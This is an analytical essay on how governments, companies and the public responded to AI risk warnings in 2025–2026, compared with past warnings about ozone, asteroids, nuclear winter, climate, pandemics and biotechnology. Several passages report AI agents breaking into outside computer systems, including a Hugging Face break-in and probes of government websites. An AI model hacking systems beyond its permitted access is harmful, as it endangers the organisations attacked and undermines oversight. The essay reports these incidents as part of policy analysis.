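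Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change". His department said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to the removal of bias from its remit.

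His objection concerned discrimination rather than catastrophe, and the new remit was if anything more focused on catastrophic misuse than the old one. The word "security" suggests defence against attackers more than problems with the AI itself, but the institute continued to study loss of control, and that July it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American government was more hostile to its old institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet the centre was still supposed to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Someone who read only the new name, and not the list of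 duties, would conclude that the government had stopped worrying. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public got that impression, or whether more than a few people noticed the change.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report, loosely comparable to the assessments of the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, about a hundred experts contributed, and about thirty countries nominated members of an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the next in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. A regular report lets journalists plan coverage in advance and gives them a source that no single company or campaign controls.

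The International AI Safety Report also gives official standing to disagreements among experts. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. As with the AI Impacts surveys, this could raise or lower a reader's concern, depending on what they had assumed experts believe. The report describes the evidence without recommending particular policies, which probably made it easier for governments with very different views to take part.

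Supporters hope the report gives officials a common understanding of the risks. That is plausible, but no one seems to have published measurements of its effect on public concern, news coverage or budgets.

### The White House Accord

By 2026 the American government was moving back towards checking AI models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets officials, if developers agree, examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. According to Fortune (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared the order to a mandatory Biden-era rule that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

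The order was politically awkward for Trump because it revived something like a policy he had abolished, which makes it a more believable sign of concern than a speech would have been. But outsiders could see little of the review process, so although it might make people safer, the public couldn't learn much from it about the danger. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews, objecting that the government was getting early access to models through a confidential process (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

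The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, was meant to be seen. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into systems |
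| Internal checks | Give a team the power to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed |

The accord can be read as an admission that something is wrong. Trump had spent several weeks calling fears about AI a hoax (The National, *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears*, 2026), yet he signed a document about models that break into computers. The companies accepted that outsiders should check their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

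The accord can also be read as an attempt to reassure people. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology was working as intended. Mark Zuckerberg posted that the accord "should give people more confidence", in a message reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

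How much the accord should alarm or reassure anyone depends partly on how much it requires of the companies, which appears to be very little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official who negotiated enforceable agreements with companies for the American committee that reviews foreign investment. The article points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, words that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody could show that a company had broken them. The firmer word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single method of testing.

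In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI regulation, noted that the signatories had not defined terms such as "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Gary Marcus pointed out in the same article that they had not committed to slowing AI development, although Amodei had called for it and Musk had agreed less than three weeks before. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the blog AI Central, argues that all the signatories already had such internal controls, and that the accord committed them to less than they had publicly demanded of themselves. It also suggests that they hope to write the rules their smaller rivals will later have to follow.

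If AI Central is right about the existing controls, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a company's signature, because the company would have signed whether or not it feared its own models. The outside audits could provide better evidence. If a company published a critical audit and then delayed a product because of it, that would be a much stronger sign of concern than any signature, because the delay would cost the company money.

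### Other official acts that autumn

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and public communications. The White House said the older term no longer did justice to systems that "amplify human ingenuity", so the change was meant to convey pride. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and the order imposes no duties on companies. But researchers already used "superintelligence" for the machine they feared, and people polled about banning superintelligence may now think the question covers ordinary chatbots.

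In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its stated concerns are misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and its duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Someone who judged the danger of AI from these duties would worry about theft and hacking, and would find little about AI systems escaping human control.

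The United States and China had discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was still not operating, and the two countries relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). People who heard the announcement in September may well believe the mechanism already exists.

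### What people wanted after the accord

Reuters and Ipsos began a national poll the day after the signing and finished it on 5 October. Of 3,526 registered voters, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, including a third of Republicans (CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, also released results from early October in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Georgia then telephoned 1,000 likely voters in that state between 7 and 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Most people in all three polls wanted the government to do more:

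| Poll | What people supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA (Reuters/Ipsos) | Stricter government regulation of AI | 61% | 80% |
| Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 61% | 74% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Government doing more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% |

The identical Republican figures are a coincidence, since the questions and voters differed. The Georgia question is the closest to the choice the accord presented. Nearly seven in ten voters there rejected self-regulation, including most Republicans, even though a Republican president had just praised the companies for policing themselves.

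These polls show that the accord did not satisfy most people, but they can't show whether it reassured some of them, because none repeated a question asked just before the signing. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most of its interviews probably took place before the signing, but no later poll seems to have repeated the question. Nor does any poll seem to have asked how many people had heard of the accord, and only those people could have been reassured by it.

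Navigator also asked people to choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, while 21% chose AI companies. The accord gives independent experts a role as auditors, but leaves each company to find its own. People who trust independent experts may not trust those whom a company has picked and presumably pays.

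Reuters repeated one question about catastrophe. In October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The Hugging Face break-in, the September warnings and the accord all came between the two polls. The warnings may have raised concern and the accord lowered it again. A simpler explanation is that many people already thought this could happen, and saying so again doesn't show whether they now worry more.

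People's priorities changed far more. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the five-point rise from September to October is larger than chance would usually produce. The accord did not stop this rise, as a strongly reassuring act might have done. But an election campaign full of arguments about data centres was under way at the same time. AI also remained far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose.

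### When companies hold back

A company can send a more expensive signal on its own by giving up something it could have sold. Publishing a safety policy costs little until the policy stops a product. Pausing training leaves costly computers idle and lets rivals catch up. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Nautilus noted that at the end of the month the company announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to Basu, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

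Anthropic's warning to investors was a weaker signal of concern. Basu reported that the company's leaked prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Companies that sell shares list everything that might go wrong, partly because investors can sue them over a danger they left out. The warning would probably be there even if the executives thought such a catastrophe very unlikely.

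OpenAI may have had other reasons to hold its model back. On the day of the accord, a legal non-profit sued it over the Hugging Face break-in, and *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Another incident would have been very damaging. But fear of a lawsuit is evidence of danger, because OpenAI would have had less reason to withhold the model if it had been sure the model would behave safely.

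A customer who heard that OpenAI had withheld a model might become more afraid of AI or be relieved that the company was willing to stop. There seems to be no published poll on this. OpenAI was also responding to a specific danger, since its agents had already broken into other organisations' computers. Withholding the model is good evidence that the company took that danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of what its executives think about human extinction.

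## What happened with other neglected risks

Polls and experiments on AI cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether an early warning eventually changes what governments do. Researchers have also warned about ozone depletion, asteroids, nuclear winter, climate change, pandemics and two kinds of biological experiment, and all but the most recent of these warnings are old enough to have a known outcome.

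### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from most ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere unchanged. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Few scientists publicly backed the warning at first, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by people who worked on the later phase-out.

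Molina and Rowland themselves held a press conference, with help from an environmental group, and warned that losing a tenth of the ozone layer could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They also called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays. Manufacturers responded with full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two men were Soviet agents.

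SC Johnson and a few other companies then began selling sprays without CFCs and advertised against rivals that still used them. The substitutes were cheaper, and almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring. They blamed CFCs, though nobody had yet proved the connection, and NASA's pictures of the "ozone hole" became famous. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Its limits were weak at first, but governments tightened them repeatedly, and by 2017 they had phased out 99% of the substances it controls.

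New Statesman (2012) concludes that "If you want to spur action, you need a disaster." The dates only partly support this. The ozone hole probably hastened the treaty, but the American ban on sprays came seven years before the British announcement, and 34 countries agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer two months before the announcement. Japanese scientists had published the first report of the seasonal thinning in 1984 but did not bring it to politicians' attention.

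Cost may have mattered as much as the hole. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. At most, then, a refrigerator that held 200 grams of coolant would have become more expensive by

0.2 × (5 − 1) × $1.75 = $1.40

The New Republic adds that DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had spent a decade researching alternatives because its patents were going to expire. A CFC ban, which would have hurt DuPont earlier, could now help it sell those alternatives.

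### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay with far more iridium than rocks on Earth normally contain. Few astronomers were then looking for objects that might hit the planet. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) describes only a handful of surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, two of which shared a small telescope.

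In 1991, Congress asked NASA for the first time to study the danger of asteroid impacts. NASA credits the request to George Brown, who chaired the House science committee and had a physics degree. The agency proposed six telescopes, at a cost of about $50 million plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run them, but nobody built them.

In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter while astronomers all over the world watched. Landis and colleagues think this significantly boosted the search for near-Earth objects. Brown's committee pressed NASA again, and in 1998 Congress directed the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA reached that goal at the end of 2010, mostly by refurbishing old telescopes.

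The comet was one of several influences. EarthSky's *20 years of tracking Near-Earth Objects* recounts how astronomers announced in March 1998 that an asteroid nearly a kilometre wide might hit Earth in 2028. Further calculations soon ruled that out, but two Hollywood films about impacts followed within months. Researchers had also won Congress's attention three years before the comet, but they had not won any money.

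Campaigners kept up the pressure with *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003), which used the comet to show what a large impact could do to Earth. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The law, reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), calls such objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind" and draws on the Alvarez hypothesis by mentioning the extinction of the dinosaurs. But the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that the administration did not budget for the search and Congress approved no new funding. By about 2023 astronomers had found fewer than 40% of these objects.

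There was never much public pressure for action on asteroids, and Americans still worry less about them than about AI as a cause of extinction. A few scientists and one committed congressman secured a modest programme because it cost little and no industry stood to lose from it.

### Nuclear winter

The dinosaur theory, in which dust from an asteroid blocked the sun, also helped inspire a warning that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might do the same. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing a history of the subject by Paul Rubinson, traces the astronomer Carl Sagan's interest to that theory and to Sagan's own work on dust storms on Mars.

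In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would set cities on fire and send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight, so people in countries far from the fighting would also freeze and starve. In their main scenario, temperatures on land fell to about −20 °C within a month and stayed below normal for 300 days (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*).

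Sagan was already famous from television when he announced the nuclear winter findings in October 1983. He hired a public relations firm, toured universities and appeared in a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. Knoblauch estimates that Sagan reached tens of millions of Americans that evening alone. Many of them were already frightened, because a large movement to freeze the number of nuclear weapons had begun before the public heard of nuclear winter.

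Sagan (1983) expected policymakers to resist the finding of nuclear winter because it might look like a "retroactive rebuke" to everyone responsible for the arms race. But Congress held several hearings and ordered the Pentagon to review the research. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon said the possibility of nuclear winter only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. That March, Sagan proposed joint research with Soviet scientists. Richard Perle, a senior defence official, dismissed the idea, saying the Soviets tainted their findings with politics (Los Angeles Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*). Congress still went on to require talks with Moscow about joint studies.

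In an interview on 11 February 1985, President Reagan recalled a volcano that had caused a year without a summer, wondered what a whole nuclear exchange would do, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). He was arguing for his missile defence programme, announced in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's warning. A Retro Report film includes part of this answer but leaves out the argument for missile defence, which makes Reagan sound more persuaded by the warning than he was.

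Mikhail Gorbachev seems to have been more receptive. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. But the two leaders had already signed their first big treaty the year before, and his praise for a popular American may have been partly diplomatic courtesy. Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. American officials suspected that Moscow was using the theory as propaganda, and the Soviet authorities did not want their own citizens discussing it. They tried Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who publicised it, for "aggravated hooliganism".

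Historians disagree about how much the nuclear winter warning achieved. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in both countries. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) goes further and credits it with helping to protect the world from nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it significantly affected either government's arms policy. Rubinson's claim is easier to defend, because a theory can influence debate without changing policy.

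### The cost of overstating a forecast

Sagan's model of nuclear winter treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans or winds. Better models predicted less cooling, and by 1986 some scientists described a "nuclear fall" that people could survive. Sagan had called human extinction a real possibility in a film about the original findings, but the atmospheric scientist Starley Thompson said that nothing in his own simulations led him to believe that.

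Frank von Hippel, a physicist who worked on arms control, told Retro Report that many people concluded the concern was exaggerated and they could stop worrying. That was a mistake, because the milder forecasts still included serious damage to harvests and, as Scouras and colleagues note, nobody disproved the central claim that a nuclear war could change the climate. In 2007, a newer model of a large war predicted global cooling of 7 to 8 °C and a 45% fall in rain and snow.

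A second forecast did further damage. In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan, Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen predicted from the theory of nuclear winter that the smoke could affect the climate far away. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Britain's Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory instead predicted little effect on global temperatures. They were right, because although the smoke darkened the Gulf, too little of it reached the stratosphere to affect the global climate. According to Discover (1992), the nuclear winter researchers had assumed that oily smoke would not mix with water, so rain would remove little of it. One scientist complained to the magazine that in a "sound-bite environment" the qualifications disappear and a researcher is stuck with a single prediction.

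The Cold War ended the same year, and research and official interest in nuclear winter collapsed. Scientists returned to the subject in 2007 with studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Congress has held no hearings on those studies, but it did order a new scientific review in a defence law for 2021.

### Climate change

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The day was very hot, in a summer of severe drought, and the testimony made front pages. Timothy Wirth, the senator who organised the hearing, had cited nuclear winter three years earlier to argue for building fewer weapons.

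Hansen had told senators much the same thing the previous November, but it drew little attention. His later testimony probably got more notice because of the drought. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that scientists' claims about warming drew little public attention until the drought caused a scare, and that people became less receptive again once it was over. He thinks warnings about the environment and nuclear war are most effective when they coincide with dramatic real events.

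Few dangers have had as many researchers as climate change, or such prominent ones. Governments responded by setting up the UN's climate panel in 1988, signing a framework treaty in 1992 and agreeing on binding emissions targets for rich countries in Kyoto in 1997. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto agreement, and the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

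Part of the reason is that replacing CFCs did not require anyone to live differently, as The New Republic points out, and oil and coal companies had far more to lose than DuPont. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says that the first people to suffer from climate change may have done little to cause it, and that many of those it will hurt most have not been born. Climate change is also harder to picture. The sociologist Riley Dunlap told The New Republic that people could see the ozone hole on a computer map and connect it with skin cancer.

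The press also made scientists appear more divided than they were. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that its causes are entirely natural, although the UN panel had rejected the second view. Reporters created this false balance by following their profession's normal rule of presenting both sides, and opponents of regulation made sure there was a second side to quote. According to Knoblauch, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace some of this opposition to an institute that conservative scientists had founded to oppose arms control campaigners such as Sagan.

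The public also divided by party on global warming, which false balance can't fully explain. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with four in ten Republicans. Both groups could read the same newspapers, so partisans probably took cues from their leaders and the media they trusted as much as from scientists.

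### Pandemics before 2020

Pandemic specialists had nearly all the advantages that campaigners on other risks lacked. They belonged to a large, established profession and broadly agreed that another pandemic would come. No powerful industry opposed them, and repeated outbreaks, including SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, supported their case.

Each scare led to action that did not last. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress provided most of it. The government used up much of its stock of protective masks in 2009 and never fully replaced them. In 2015 Bill Gates warned in a widely watched talk that the world was not ready for the next epidemic. A year later an international commission asked for $4.5 billion a year, less than a dollar per person on Earth, and governments provided far less. An international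 index published in October 2019, weeks before Covid-19 appeared, found that no country was fully prepared but ranked the United States first, which may have reassured some readers.

Pandemic preparedness is at a political disadvantage because it needs money every year and, when it works, nothing happens. A minister who cuts it therefore faces no political consequences until the next outbreak. The search for smaller asteroids had a milder form of this problem when Congress ordered it without funding it.

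### Scientists who warned about their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into human gut bacteria. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA research.

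About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They decided that experiments that might be more dangerous needed stronger physical barriers and bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. Scientists disagreed about how great the danger was, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, soon regretted signing it.

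The alarm also spread beyond the scientists who had raised it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. Members of Congress proposed laws that many biologists considered excessive, but none passed. No disaster followed, and the institutes relaxed most of their rules over the next few years. Either the danger was small or the early precautions were enough, but we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

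Mirror life is a similar recent case. Proteins and DNA are built from molecules that could also exist as mirror images, much as a left glove mirrors a right one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating bacteria made entirely of these mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from infecting people, animals and crops. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either.

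Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that work. The 38 thought such a cell was at least ten years away, and asked funders not to support attempts to make one. Researchers have held several meetings since, but no country seems to have passed a law specifically against making mirror cells. Most people have probably never heard of mirror life, but that may matter little if the few laboratories that could make it agree not to.

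### What separated the cases

| Risk | Researchers at first | Event people could see | Cost of the remedy | Industry opposition | Expert agreement | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Two, with few public backers | Ozone hole, 1985 | Low | Strong, then divided | Grew over a decade | US spray ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 |
| Asteroids | A few small teams | Comet hitting Jupiter, 1994 | Low | None | High | Survey orders in 1998 and 2005 |
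| Nuclear winter | Five | None | Very high if it meant disarming | From the military, not industry | Divided on severity | Hearings and reports |
| Climate change | Many by 1988 | Drought, 1988 | Very high | Strong | High | Treaties, but emissions rose |
| Pandemics | A whole profession | Repeated outbreaks | Moderate, every year | Little | High | Plans and stockpiles that lapsed |
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven signatories | None | Low | Little | Divided on the danger | Research rules in 1976 |
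| Mirror life | 38 authors | None | Low | None | Broad so far | No specific law |

The number of researchers working on a risk is a poor guide to what governments did about it. Climate change and pandemics had by far the most researchers, and governments fell furthest short on them. The extra researchers may still have helped, since large fields tend to form around difficult problems. But their numbers and prominence clearly did not make up for the high cost of addressing these risks.

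The cost of the remedy best fits the pattern of how governments responded. They acted fairly quickly on ozone, large asteroids and recombinant DNA, where precautions cost little, and did much less about climate change and nuclear weapons. Pandemics are an exception, perhaps because preparing for them requires constant spending. Calling a remedy cheap also involves some hindsight. Companies that used CFCs in refrigerators predicted severe economic harm right up to the ozone treaty, and a fair-minded official in 1980 could not have been sure they were wrong.

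A visible event seems to be helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient. Biologists succeeded in 1974 without an accident to point to, and pandemic specialists lost their funding despite several outbreaks. An event may help most when a plan is ready and lacks only money or political will, as with the asteroid survey in 1994.

Whether an industry stayed united in its opposition mattered more than the opposition itself. CFC producers disputed the science for years, but SC Johnson could win customers by abandoning CFCs and DuPont could sell the substitutes. Most oil companies had no similar way to benefit from giving up oil.

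Expert agreement is the most surprising of the four. The gateway belief model suggests there should be more action where experts agree, but recombinant DNA got more action than pandemics or climate change, even though experts were divided about it and agreed about the other two. Agreement probably helps when opponents are casting doubt on the science, but it doesn't provide the money for a remedy. The biologists of 1974 only had to agree that caution was sensible until they knew more.

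### Where AI is like and unlike them

Like CFCs, the most powerful AI models come from a small number of companies, which makes them easier to regulate than millions of farms or power stations. The CFC industry also spent at least $20 million on research into its own risks, and AI companies now fund research into theirs. But a refrigerator manufacturer could buy another gas that did the same job, whereas a company that wants the most capable model has no safe substitute. Several AI companies may also call for a slowdown without any of them earning money from one. The Hugging Face break-in is the closest AI equivalent to the ozone hole, but it was only a small example of what researchers fear, while the hole was the predicted damage itself.

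The asteroid case shows that a few experts can get a cheap request granted by an interested politician, and testing AI models is a similarly cheap request. But nobody can calculate when an AI system might escape control the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. Many people also get rich by building better AI systems, while nobody profits from asteroid impacts.

Nuclear winter is closer to AI because both warnings rest on forecasts that nobody can safely test. A few celebrities brought both to the public, and rivalry between two great powers hindered the response. Leaders also used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted, so a politician who quotes Geoffrey Hinton may not have changed his mind. The Kuwait fires show the risk of attaching dates to warnings. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone before 2030. If 2030 passes without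 a catastrophe, many people may dismiss the danger, even though a wrong date is weak evidence about whether the risk is real. One important difference is that no government profits from a nuclear war, while governments and companies expect to profit from advanced AI until something goes wrong.

Climate change is the most discouraging comparison. As with fossil fuels, a great deal of money depends on continuing to develop AI, and restricting it would affect products that people use every day. Democrats and Republicans have also begun to drift apart on AI, as they did on global warming. But the gap between the parties is still much smaller than it became on climate, and large numbers of Republicans want stricter regulation of AI. False balance is also harder to identify in coverage of AI than of climate, because experts really do disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

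The history of pandemics suggests that after a year like 2026, governments might pay for testing and incident reporting while the break-in is recent, then let both lapse after a few quiet years. Better pandemic defences would also help against a virus designed with AI.

Biologists who warned about their own work resemble the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Future of Life Institute drew this connection in 2017, when it held a conference on AI at Asilomar. But most of the scientists of 1974 worked at universities on public grants, so they could pause without losing a market to a competitor, and a funding agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. Mirror bacteria have no commercial market either. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in AI when companies were racing each other, and none of the leading laboratories stopped. AI researchers who want a pause would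 need a government to enforce it, as the funding agency did for biologists in 1976.

### Why the comparison is weak

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, which can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The effects of a cheap remedy and a divided industry can't be separated when the two occur together, as they did with CFCs. Each case also had its own causes, such as a hot summer, a congressman's interest in physics or the end of the Cold War.

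People who took part in a successful effort may also give the warnings too much credit. Andersen and colleagues write that studies published in 1975 influenced the decision to shelve American plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, which scientists feared would harm the ozone layer. But Congress had stopped paying for the American airliner in 1971, largely because of its cost and noise.

The largest problem is which warnings anyone remembers. Suppose that small groups of scientists issued 100 warnings, and that governments acted on 10 of them. Historians might write about 80% of those 10, because there is a law or a treaty to explain, but only 10% of the 90 that governments ignored. A reader would then find 8 successes and 9 failures, and conclude that such warnings succeed 47% of the time:

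8 / (8 + 9) = 0.47

The true rate would be 10%. These numbers are invented, but the bias is real and probably makes small groups of researchers look more influential than they usually are.

Some warnings also turn out to be wrong. In 1976, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu after a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder in a few hundred of them. Whether officials listen to a warning is therefore not enough to judge its success.

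A better study would take its warnings from a source published before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the letters pages of *Science* in the 1970s. Researchers could count how many scientists worked on each danger and how often newspapers quoted them, then find out what governments did over the next twenty years. They would also need to record which dangers turned out to be real, because a government that ignored a false alarm may have judged it correctly.
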